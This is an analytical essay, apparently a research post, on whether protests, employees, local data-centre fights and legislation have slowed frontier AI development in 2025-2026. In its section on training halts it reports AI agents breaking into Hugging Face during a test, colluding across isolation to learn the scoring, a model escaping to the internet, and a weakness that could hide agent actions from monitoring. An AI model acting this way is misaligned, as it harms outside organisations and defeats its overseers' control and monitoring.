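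Employees can achieve more with a letter that makes a demand of their employer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025, the sort of reversal Piven and Cloward warned of.

AI companies have good reasons to take staff more seriously than protesters. Few people can train a frontier model, and those who leave can take their expertise to rivals who want to hire them. Employees also know what happens inside the company, so the press and legislators pay attention when one resigns in protest.

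Recruitment gives staff influence even before they join. In his November essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he claimed, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, generally likes the tactic but points out that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei is also praising his own company, and he has little way of knowing why his rivals changed their minds.

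Jacob Coxon's resignation had the most visible aftermath. He left Anthropic in early September, warning of the threat to humanity, and within days Amodei called for a slowdown and other chief executives agreed. Huamani and Chan (2026) note this sequence in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Coxon helped Amodei get a good reception by bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

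This may be right about the reception, but it doesn't explain why Amodei changed his mind. He gave two other reasons, both from the summer, and Altman said the subject had been a major topic at OpenAI for weeks. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published rather than what he thought.

### What chief executives have said about pausing

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country stopped too. He said he thought so. Michaël Trazzi had demanded something close to this four months earlier, while on hunger strike outside Hassabis's office. But Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and his condition covered countries as well as companies. There is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him.

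Amodei went further in one respect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote on 12 September that AI companies had to start improving their models more slowly now so that safety work could keep up. He still thought the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause had been premature. He argued that the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents, and he compared studying the risks with them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, as reported in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

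He changed his mind because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He feared that within six to twelve months more capable agents with the same faults could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

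He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

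Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Hassabis was supportive too. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), all this took nine hours.

The agreement was weaker than it appeared, and nobody promised to stop if the others did. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea an attempt to hold back China.

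Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, a court may treat them as a cartel. Amodei has said the US government would need to issue a narrow waiver. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down, though the accord that companies signed with Trump on 29 September may reduce the legal risk of such cooperation.

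Some critics think the companies want rules because rules would protect them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that large companies already have the safety teams and auditors that new laws would require, whereas smaller competitors would have to start paying for them. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has made a similar accusation. This is a good reason to read the companies' proposals carefully, but it does not explain why a company would delay its own models, since a delay helps competitors of every size.

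### Why OpenAI and Anthropic halted training

Three halts to training have become public since August 2026.

| Company and start | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of its frontier training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for some training; the largest run waited until 28 August | Better safeguards after a model escaped its test environment |
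| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

The first two followed a series of incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

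Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training and was moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates. The paused training included reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns a numerical reward for success.

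Protest is a poor explanation for this pause. The July marchers in San Francisco went to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so their march can't explain why OpenAI stopped in August and Anthropic waited until November. OpenAI was the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Staff may have had more influence, since OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter three weeks before the announcement. But he would have had good reason to worry about the attack even without the letter.

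OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Only about two dozen people had protested in San Francisco three days earlier. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its closed environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had managed to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

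OpenAI therefore halted for a specific technical reason and resumed once it thought it had dealt with the problem. Outsiders have only partly been able to check this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

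Legal risk may have made OpenAI take the incidents more seriously. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might sue. The Federal Trade Commission had also been investigating AI companies for weeks before it disclosed this on 30 September. The prospect of lawsuits or regulatory action would give a company reason to show that it had acted responsibly. Both risks arose from what the agents had done, though, so they may explain the strength of OpenAI's response but not its original cause.

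Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Amodei (2026) announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that no incident or credible fear of one had caused it. Anthropic had decided to demand a higher standard before pretraining its next model. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, gives a model its basic abilities. Anthropic needed time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend).

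Besides postponing a date, Anthropic appears to have moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 other employees following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

Expected regulation probably contributed to the delay. Most of the essay sets out principles for a federal law, and a company that wants Congress to impose safety standards is more persuasive if it has already given something up to meet them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its weights, which are among its most valuable assets. Incidents may also have mattered indirectly. Amodei denied that they were behind this particular delay, but in September he had cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason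 for the whole industry to slow down.

It would be a mistake to credit protesters with Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining unless internal messages or testimony show that they influenced it. The best argument for their influence is the timing, since Amodei announced the delay 11 days after people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day of its stock-market debut. But he said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining "from November", so it had probably made the decision, or at least begun to discuss it, before that protest. The delay also fell short of the protesters' demand for a ban on AI systems that design their successors.

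The timing of the debut also weakens the more cynical explanation that Anthropic wanted to impress investors with its caution, because announcing the delay before the share sale would have served that purpose better. Anthropic might have had other reasons to look responsible once it was listed, but a delay in a close race is a large sacrifice to make for publicity.

Protest could still have contributed to all three halts by making the public or employees more worried. The polls hardly moved over the summer, so they offer little evidence that protest worried the public. Nobody has published evidence on whether marches influenced employees.

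### How these halts differ from the pause that campaigners want

Each company intended to continue with better safeguards, and chose what to stop, for how long, and what had to improve before it resumed. The global pause that PauseAI wants would take those choices away from the companies.

The halts were also partial. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its delay, and Amodei expects this to make up for some of the lost time. Both companies kept selling their existing models, though most pause proposals would allow that. Even the 2023 open letter, which Amodei considers premature, asked for a six-month pause, more than four times as long as Anthropic's minimum.

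Most importantly, no rival had to stop. If one company halts, its next model may be safer, but the frontier slows only if that company was ahead or others follow. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap also means competitors could use most of the six weeks to catch up.

A conditional pause would solve this problem, but none of the three halts was conditional. OpenAI and Anthropic went further than Trazzi asked by stopping alone, without asking anything of their rivals. But neither has made the commitment Trazzi did ask for, to stop for longer if the rest of the industry does, which could stop everyone.

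### The argument over a longer pause

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI and that its benefits are great, and he believes Anthropic can build it safely. He said the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The companies' most common objection to pausing is that rivals would carry on. This is a strong argument against one company stopping alone for a year, since a less careful competitor might take the lead, but a weak one against a conditional pause, in which rivals would stop too. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American models. If only American companies paused and Chinese companies kept their current pace, China could catch up in less than a year.

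Campaigners reply that the United States should use the time to seek an agreement. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group whose leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, joined the November protest outside Anthropic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research, but go as slowly as they could without losing. The risk is that the talks fail and the United States gives up part of its lead for nothing.

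An agreement would also need checks, and the companies' own behaviour partly justifies their scepticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the companies' decision to let evaluators in, but writes that they have not given them all the access their promise implied, because they have trade secrets to protect. If American companies are reluctant to show everything to evaluators they invited, Chinese companies are unlikely to be more willing to admit foreign inspectors. Campaigners answer that inspectors could monitor the hardware, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few firms can make. That would work much better against large training runs than against the kind of small-scale research that Anthropic is continuing.

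The companies also say that safety research needs frontier models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria was convincing in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with models too weak to show the behaviour they feared, but it is less convincing now. In his September essay, Amodei himself called today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers could study these models throughout a pause on larger ones. They would eventually have to test their methods on more capable models, but that is an argument about how long a pause should last.

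The most important disagreement is probably over how long the pause needs to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland and his colleagues expect that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. American companies might be able to slow down for long enough on their own if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, a slowdown without China would only postpone the problem.

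Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Hassabis has answered a similar question. If Amodei said yes, campaigners would know that his main objection concerns China and that a treaty could in principle remove it. If he said no, a treaty would not be enough to win him over.

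## Do campaigns against data centres win more than campaigns against AI models?

Developers usually need permission from local officials to build a data centre, and those officials hear from neighbours before deciding. Opponents have helped to stop dozens of data centres this way since the beginning of 2025. No protest is known to have stopped a company from training a model, and Amodei can ignore questions about a pause indefinitely.

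### What a developer needs before building

A data centre developer first needs land, often hundreds of acres near high-voltage power lines. Much of it is farmland, so the developer has to ask a council or county board to rezone it. Some places instead allow data centres "by right", which means officials must approve any proposal that meets the written standards. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has ended by-right approval, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). Officials there can now refuse projects they would once have had to accept.

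The developer also needs permits for the building and for its backup generators, which usually burn diesel. Many data centres use water for cooling, so the local utility has to agree to supply it. The power company has to work out whether the grid can carry the extra load and what new lines it would need, and state regulators often decide who pays for them. Many developers also ask for tax relief. If a council refuses, the project can still go ahead, but the developer may prefer a town that grants it.

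Refusing any one of these approvals can block a data centre, though companies can get round some more easily than others. A company that can't get a grid connection can burn gas to generate its own electricity. Permit requirements also work only if somebody enforces them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre drew on 59 gas turbines that had no permits.

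Once a data centre is running, its owner can train a new model there without permission or a hearing, and the neighbours probably won't know that training has begun. The owner needs new approvals only for another building or more power. Local opponents therefore have most of their influence before construction starts.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Published totals for data centre projects stopped or delayed by opposition range from tens of billions of dollars to hundreds of billions, mainly because their compilers count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026* combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition, in *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) and *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren's *Data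 center cancellations double* (2026) reports Relae's count of projects that stopped because of community pushback.

| Counter and period | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion (the same page gives both) |
| Data Center Watch, January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
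| Data Center Watch, April–June 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap, January–March 2026 | Cancelled | At least 20 | Over $41.7 billion |
| Heatmap, January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not stated | Over $260 billion |
| Relae, July–September 2026 (McLaren) | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch uses large language models and human analysts to compile its figures. Its funder, 10a Labs, does research for AI companies. Heatmap's staff review press reports, public records and project announcements. Data Center Watch and Heatmap both sell detailed data about local opposition, which gives them a commercial reason to present the opposition as a serious problem for developers.

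Delays probably make up most of Data Center Watch's totals. Its first report, which covered about two years to March 2025, separated blocked projects ($18 billion) from delayed ones ($46 billion), according to Exponent. If the same proportions held in the first quarter of 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion, which is close to Heatmap's figure for cancellations. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) is therefore misleading when it says that American towns "stopped the construction" of $130 billion of AI infrastructure in three months.

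Some of the projects in that first report should not count as victories for residents. Exponent notes that no local group had opposed several of the large ones, whose developers had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby.

The number of cancelled projects is a better guide than their value. Heatmap put cancelled investment for July to September 2026 at about $130 billion, twice Relae's estimate for the same months. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose a planned investment. A few very large proposals can also change a quarterly total substantially.

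Relae counted fewer projects but recorded who stopped each one. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and ruled out four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A developer may withdraw because it expects to lose the vote, or because it could not secure electricity or a tenant.

Opponents stopped two data centre projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Heatmap figures reported in *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (Smolaks, 2026). Part of the increase reflects the larger number of proposals. Most proposals meet no organised resistance. In January 2026 opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, and about 40 percent of the projects that faced sustained opposition ended in cancellation. By October Heatmap put that share for 2026 at about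 half.

A sustained campaign against a data centre therefore seems to have close to an even chance of winning. This may slightly overstate what campaigning achieves, since people are more likely to keep fighting when they think they can win, and developers with weak finances give up sooner. Even so, these campaigns have a far better record than campaigns against AI models.

### Most Americans don't want one nearby

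In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near where they live. Random Lengths News reports that Americans were roughly evenly split a year earlier. The headline of TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* puts local opposition lower, at 59 percent. General attitudes to AI barely moved over the summer, so views of data centres seem to have changed much faster than views of AI.

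People also protest against data centres in far more places than against AI companies. Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states during one weekend in July, according to Tom's Hardware. Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later.

Opponents of data centres mostly have local complaints. Egan compares them with earlier objections to fracking, wind farms and power lines, where people worried about land, water, noise, lights and the price of electricity. Fortune (2026) quotes one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, on who she thought would pay for new infrastructure: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) also lists AI's threat to jobs among the reasons for opposition, after power bills, land and water.

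### Three local fights

In February 2026 people in New Brunswick, New Jersey, learned of a plan for a 27,000-square-foot data centre at 100 Jersey Avenue. Less than two weeks later, more than 300 of them came to a council meeting in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the site's permitted uses and to restore a public park from the original plan, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

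The residents won outright, and their pressure is the obvious explanation, because the council acted within days of the public learning of the plan. But the planned building was far too small to train a frontier model, so the decision made no difference to the leading AI companies.

The Sentinel Grove Technology Park near Port St. Lucie, Florida, was a much larger project. It would have used up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a medium-sized city, and brought as much as $13.5 billion of investment. Its developers expected objections, so they promised to supply their own water and to set the 60-foot buildings back far enough that drivers could not see them. The project was still controversial, and in October 2025 it lost a key planning board vote.

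Heatmap reports that the developers did not withdraw until February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed AI regulation in the state legislature. The project might still have survived the October vote, because planning boards in Florida usually advise elected commissioners, who make the final decision. Local opposition had endangered the project, but the prospect of a new state law may have ended it.

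Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, lost their fight against a data centre after seeming to win it. The developer Related Digital wanted to build it for OpenAI and Oracle on several hundred acres of farmland. People objected to losing the farmland and worried about their wells, noise and electricity bills. In September 2025 the township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning the land.

Related Digital and the landowners sued within days under a Michigan law that stops a community from entirely excluding a lawful land use when there is a demonstrated need for it. The township could not easily afford a long case against wealthy opponents, and it settled in October. The developer could build, but it accepted limits on noise and water use and promised about $14 million for local purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation. Construction of the $16 billion project began within weeks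 of the vote against it, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026 the township also granted the data centre tax breaks, citing legal risks, according to Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026).

A small community's veto is therefore weaker than it looks. A company that has already found land, power and a customer has a strong reason to sue, and a board may back down even if it might have won in court. New Brunswick was in a stronger position, partly because its council changed the rules for the site before the project had gone far.

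Residents can also try to recall officials who support a project. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the following month, according to Exponent. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, opponents of a $15 billion data centre for OpenAI and Oracle launched a petition in December 2025 to recall the mayor, Ted Neitzke, for supporting the project (Commercial Observer's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Scrambled the Calculations Behind the Asset* (2026)).

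### What developers offer a town

Developers argue that a data centre brings construction work and then pays taxes for decades without adding children to local schools or much traffic to the roads. They are right about the construction work. Spending on building data centres rose by more than 32 percent in 2025, while construction spending overall fell by more than 1 percent, according to Juriga and Ray (2026), *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition*. If a data centre is refused, an electrician in a state where little else is being built can lose a well-paid job.

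Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that building a typical data centre employed about 1,500 people at the busiest stage, but running it took only about 50. Tax revenue is a better argument for data centres, at least where officials haven't waived most of it. The auditors found that data centres provided less than 1 percent of local revenue in some Virginia communities and almost a third in others. That money can pay for schools or keep other people's taxes down.

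Companies have also begun offering to cover the costs that residents complain about. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has agreed to pay for 7 gigawatts of power for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and that the utility, Entergy, claims the deal will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy profits from the deal, so the estimate needs independent checking. But if companies can protect their neighbours from higher bills, they will have answered one of the most common objections. President Trump has been less conciliatory, saying that communities that refuse data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor."

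### From single projects to whole states

More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoria on building data centres, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A moratorium spares residents from fighting each proposal separately, but it applies only locally, so a developer can try the next county.

State measures are harder to avoid than local ones. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria on data centres in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed one for data centres that need 20 megawatts or more, but it never took effect. Data Center Watch says the state came within one House vote of a ban. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses state permits for data centres drawing 50 megawatts or more. The pause would cover any site large enough for frontier training, but not small ones.

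In August the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres. His order concerns electricity connections rather than land use, which suggests that grid strain was the main reason. By late 2025 companies had asked to connect large new users needing more than 200 gigawatts in Texas, over twice the state's record peak demand. Many requests were speculative, but the grid operator still had to deal with them. Public anger may also have contributed, since Abbott was three months from an election. Hochul faced voters in November too, and opposition to data centres was already widespread when she signed her order, so protest may have played a larger part in New York. Heatmap's totals leave out some of the projects stalled by these two pauses.

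One of the two main proposals in Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on new data centres. When Sanders first called for one, in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology, so his concerns go well beyond water and noise. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, was among those urging a national moratorium after the November elections. With Trump in office, such a bill has little chance of becoming law.

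The Ratepayer Protection Act has much broader support. It would require regulators to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades instead of spreading the cost across everyone's electricity bills. A House committee approved it by 52 votes to 0 in July, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Protest over electricity bills helped make it popular, but the act wouldn't stop anyone from building a data centre. It might make building easier by removing a reason to object.

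### Does a refusal slow AI down?

Local refusals have probably slowed AI development very little so far. The projects that opponents stopped in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). CIO Dive reports a Wood Mackenzie analysis that found American developers had 241 gigawatts of projects planned or under way by the end of that year, with about a third in active development. The stopped projects therefore equal about 2 percent of the total, or 6 percent of the part in active development.

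Cancellations have grown since then, but so have plans for new data centres. The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Heatmap's $260 billion of cancelled projects isn't directly comparable with that annual figure, because a project's planned investment is spread over several years. Much of that investment would also pay for chips, which the company can put somewhere else if a town refuses the building. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for data centres of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026, and the number of proposals remained at historic levels despite the growing opposition.

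Shortages of power and equipment may be holding construction back more than protest is. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, and mentions shortages of power and grid equipment as well as community opposition. If a developer has to wait three years for a grid connection, a six-month moratorium on construction may not delay the project at all. Some of the delays that trackers attribute to opponents would have happened anyway.

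Shortages of electricity could also make refusals more effective. A developer can easily find another field, but not one with a gigawatt of spare electricity nearby. If enough communities with good sites refuse, companies will have to accept worse ones, build their own power plants or go abroad, which would take longer or cost more. A statewide pause in Texas, which has cheap land and plenty of energy, could therefore matter much more than refusals by a hundred small towns. Any effect on AI models would be delayed, because a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build and companies can keep training in the ones they already have.

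A company with less computing power than it wanted might train a smaller model, but it might instead limit how much customers can use its existing models, or rent capacity from someone else. Campaigners who want to slow frontier training therefore can't assume that blocking a data centre will reduce the computing power used for training.

### Should AI safety campaigners join in?

Pull the Plug and Stop the AI Race have already gone some way towards joining. People whose main fear is loss of control have good arguments both for and against doing so.

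One argument for AI safety groups joining data-centre campaigns is that frontier training needs enormous buildings, which are hard to hide and slow to replace, so they are one of the few parts of AI development that outsiders can obstruct legally. Data-centre opponents also have hundreds of local organisations, an issue that people care about at home, and officials who must hold a vote, all of which AI safety groups lack. A resident who comes to a meeting about her electricity bill may stay to hear about the risks of superintelligence. Even a delay of only a few months would give safety researchers more time to work.

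One objection is that residents and AI campaigners want different things, and companies could satisfy the residents cheaply. If a developer pays for its own power lines, recycles its water and screens the building with trees, many residents will have what they wanted, and the company can still train any model it likes there. AI campaigners would then have spent scarce time and money helping a movement that succeeded without limiting frontier training.

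Data centre construction might also move to countries where campaigners have less influence. OpenAI and its partners are already building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Treaty inspectors would find it easier to check chips in Virginia than in an authoritarian state. A campaign that pushed data centres abroad could therefore make an international pause harder to enforce.

Campaigning on local issues can also be dishonest. A planning board can't refuse a building over extinction, so someone who fears extinction has a reason to tell the board she is worried about water instead. But she will lose credibility if anyone finds out that water isn't her main concern. Some of the local arguments are also open to challenge. Sam Altman says that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, while opponents can point to a project that took 29 million gallons before neighbours noticed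 low water pressure. Both figures could be right, because a particular town can have a serious shortage even if each query uses little water.

AI safety groups could avoid most of these problems by supporting measures whose stated purpose is to control AI and joining local fights only where they share the residents' objections. They would gain fewer allies, but their campaign would not end when a town settled its dispute over water.

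## Do legislatures and elections respond to public concern about AI?

Rules for AI models, unlike rules for data centers, have to come mainly from legislatures. Most Americans want more regulation, but political scientists disagree about how often the public gets what it wants.

### How closely policy follows opinion

Sociologist Paul Burstein, who argued that protest gets credit for the effects of public opinion, reviewed the research on opinion and policy in 2003. He found that opinion had influenced policy in about three-quarters of the tests. The influence remained strong when researchers accounted for parties, interest groups and elites. It was greater on issues the public considered important, presumably because politicians expect voters to notice what they do on those issues.

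The main criticism of studies that begin with polls is that they include too many issues on which politicians feel watched, because pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* began instead with hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy. Burstein addressed the same problem in a later book by taking a representative sample of policies, whether or not they were prominent. AI is an awkward case because pollsters ask about it constantly, but few voters rank it among their top concerns.

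*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined whose preferences predict US policy. It covered 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each took place within four years. Considered alone, the preferences of people on middle incomes predicted policy well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included interest groups and people richer than 90 percent of the population, that coefficient fell to 0.03, or nearly zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

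Bashir (2015) doubts that the method can separate the two income groups, because the groups usually want the same policies. He simulated data in which middle-income people had a little over half the influence of the affluent. In more than a fifth of the runs, the method still estimated that they had essentially none. In the original data, when the two groups disagreed, middle-income people got their way about as often as the affluent did.

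Bashir's criticism is a good reason not to call voters powerless, but his figures also show how hard it is to change policy at all. When at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened only 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when the same share of affluent Americans favoured it. Companies can already train models without a licence, so inaction by Congress favours them over campaigners who want to restrict training.

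### The fight over state AI laws

The companies need Congress to act on preemption. Many of them want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and their allies have tried several times since 2025 to get one.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in the budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Ban on state AI rules, in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
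| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, in a draft House bill | The sponsors split the draft into separate bills |
| July 2026 | Bar on new state duties for developers in three areas, in the FRONTIER Act | One sponsor is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

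The industry's best argument for overriding state AI laws is that a company operating nationwide can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the technology trade group CCIA (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Opponents answer that Congress has no national rules to replace those laws.

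The 99–1 vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Before the vote, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against it. These officials had their own powers to protect, and Republican senators would have found it hard to dismiss them as enemies of business. The vote is better evidence of the influence of state officials than of voters, though most voters probably agreed with the letters. Republicans were divided again in December. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor's *Debatable* that she wanted a national minimum standard that states could exceed.

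President Trump then tried to bypass Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that a Republican's bill on frontier AI was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

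Colorado weakened its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by xAI and the Justice Department. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original in 2024.

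In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft House bill that would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Companies that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build models, but could still regulate how people use them.

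Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, criticised the draft and two technology trade associations supported it. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

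The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, had a narrower preemption clause. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Opponents' objections to preemption had not changed since June, but her party had won the House 16 days earlier and no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there. The election probably explains the timing of her proposal, and the long campaign against preemption explains what she changed.

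### The House goes home

On 16 September 2026, four days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home until after the midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had in effect asked him to keep the House in session until it had done "something decisive" about AI, but the minority leader can't force the House to stay in session.

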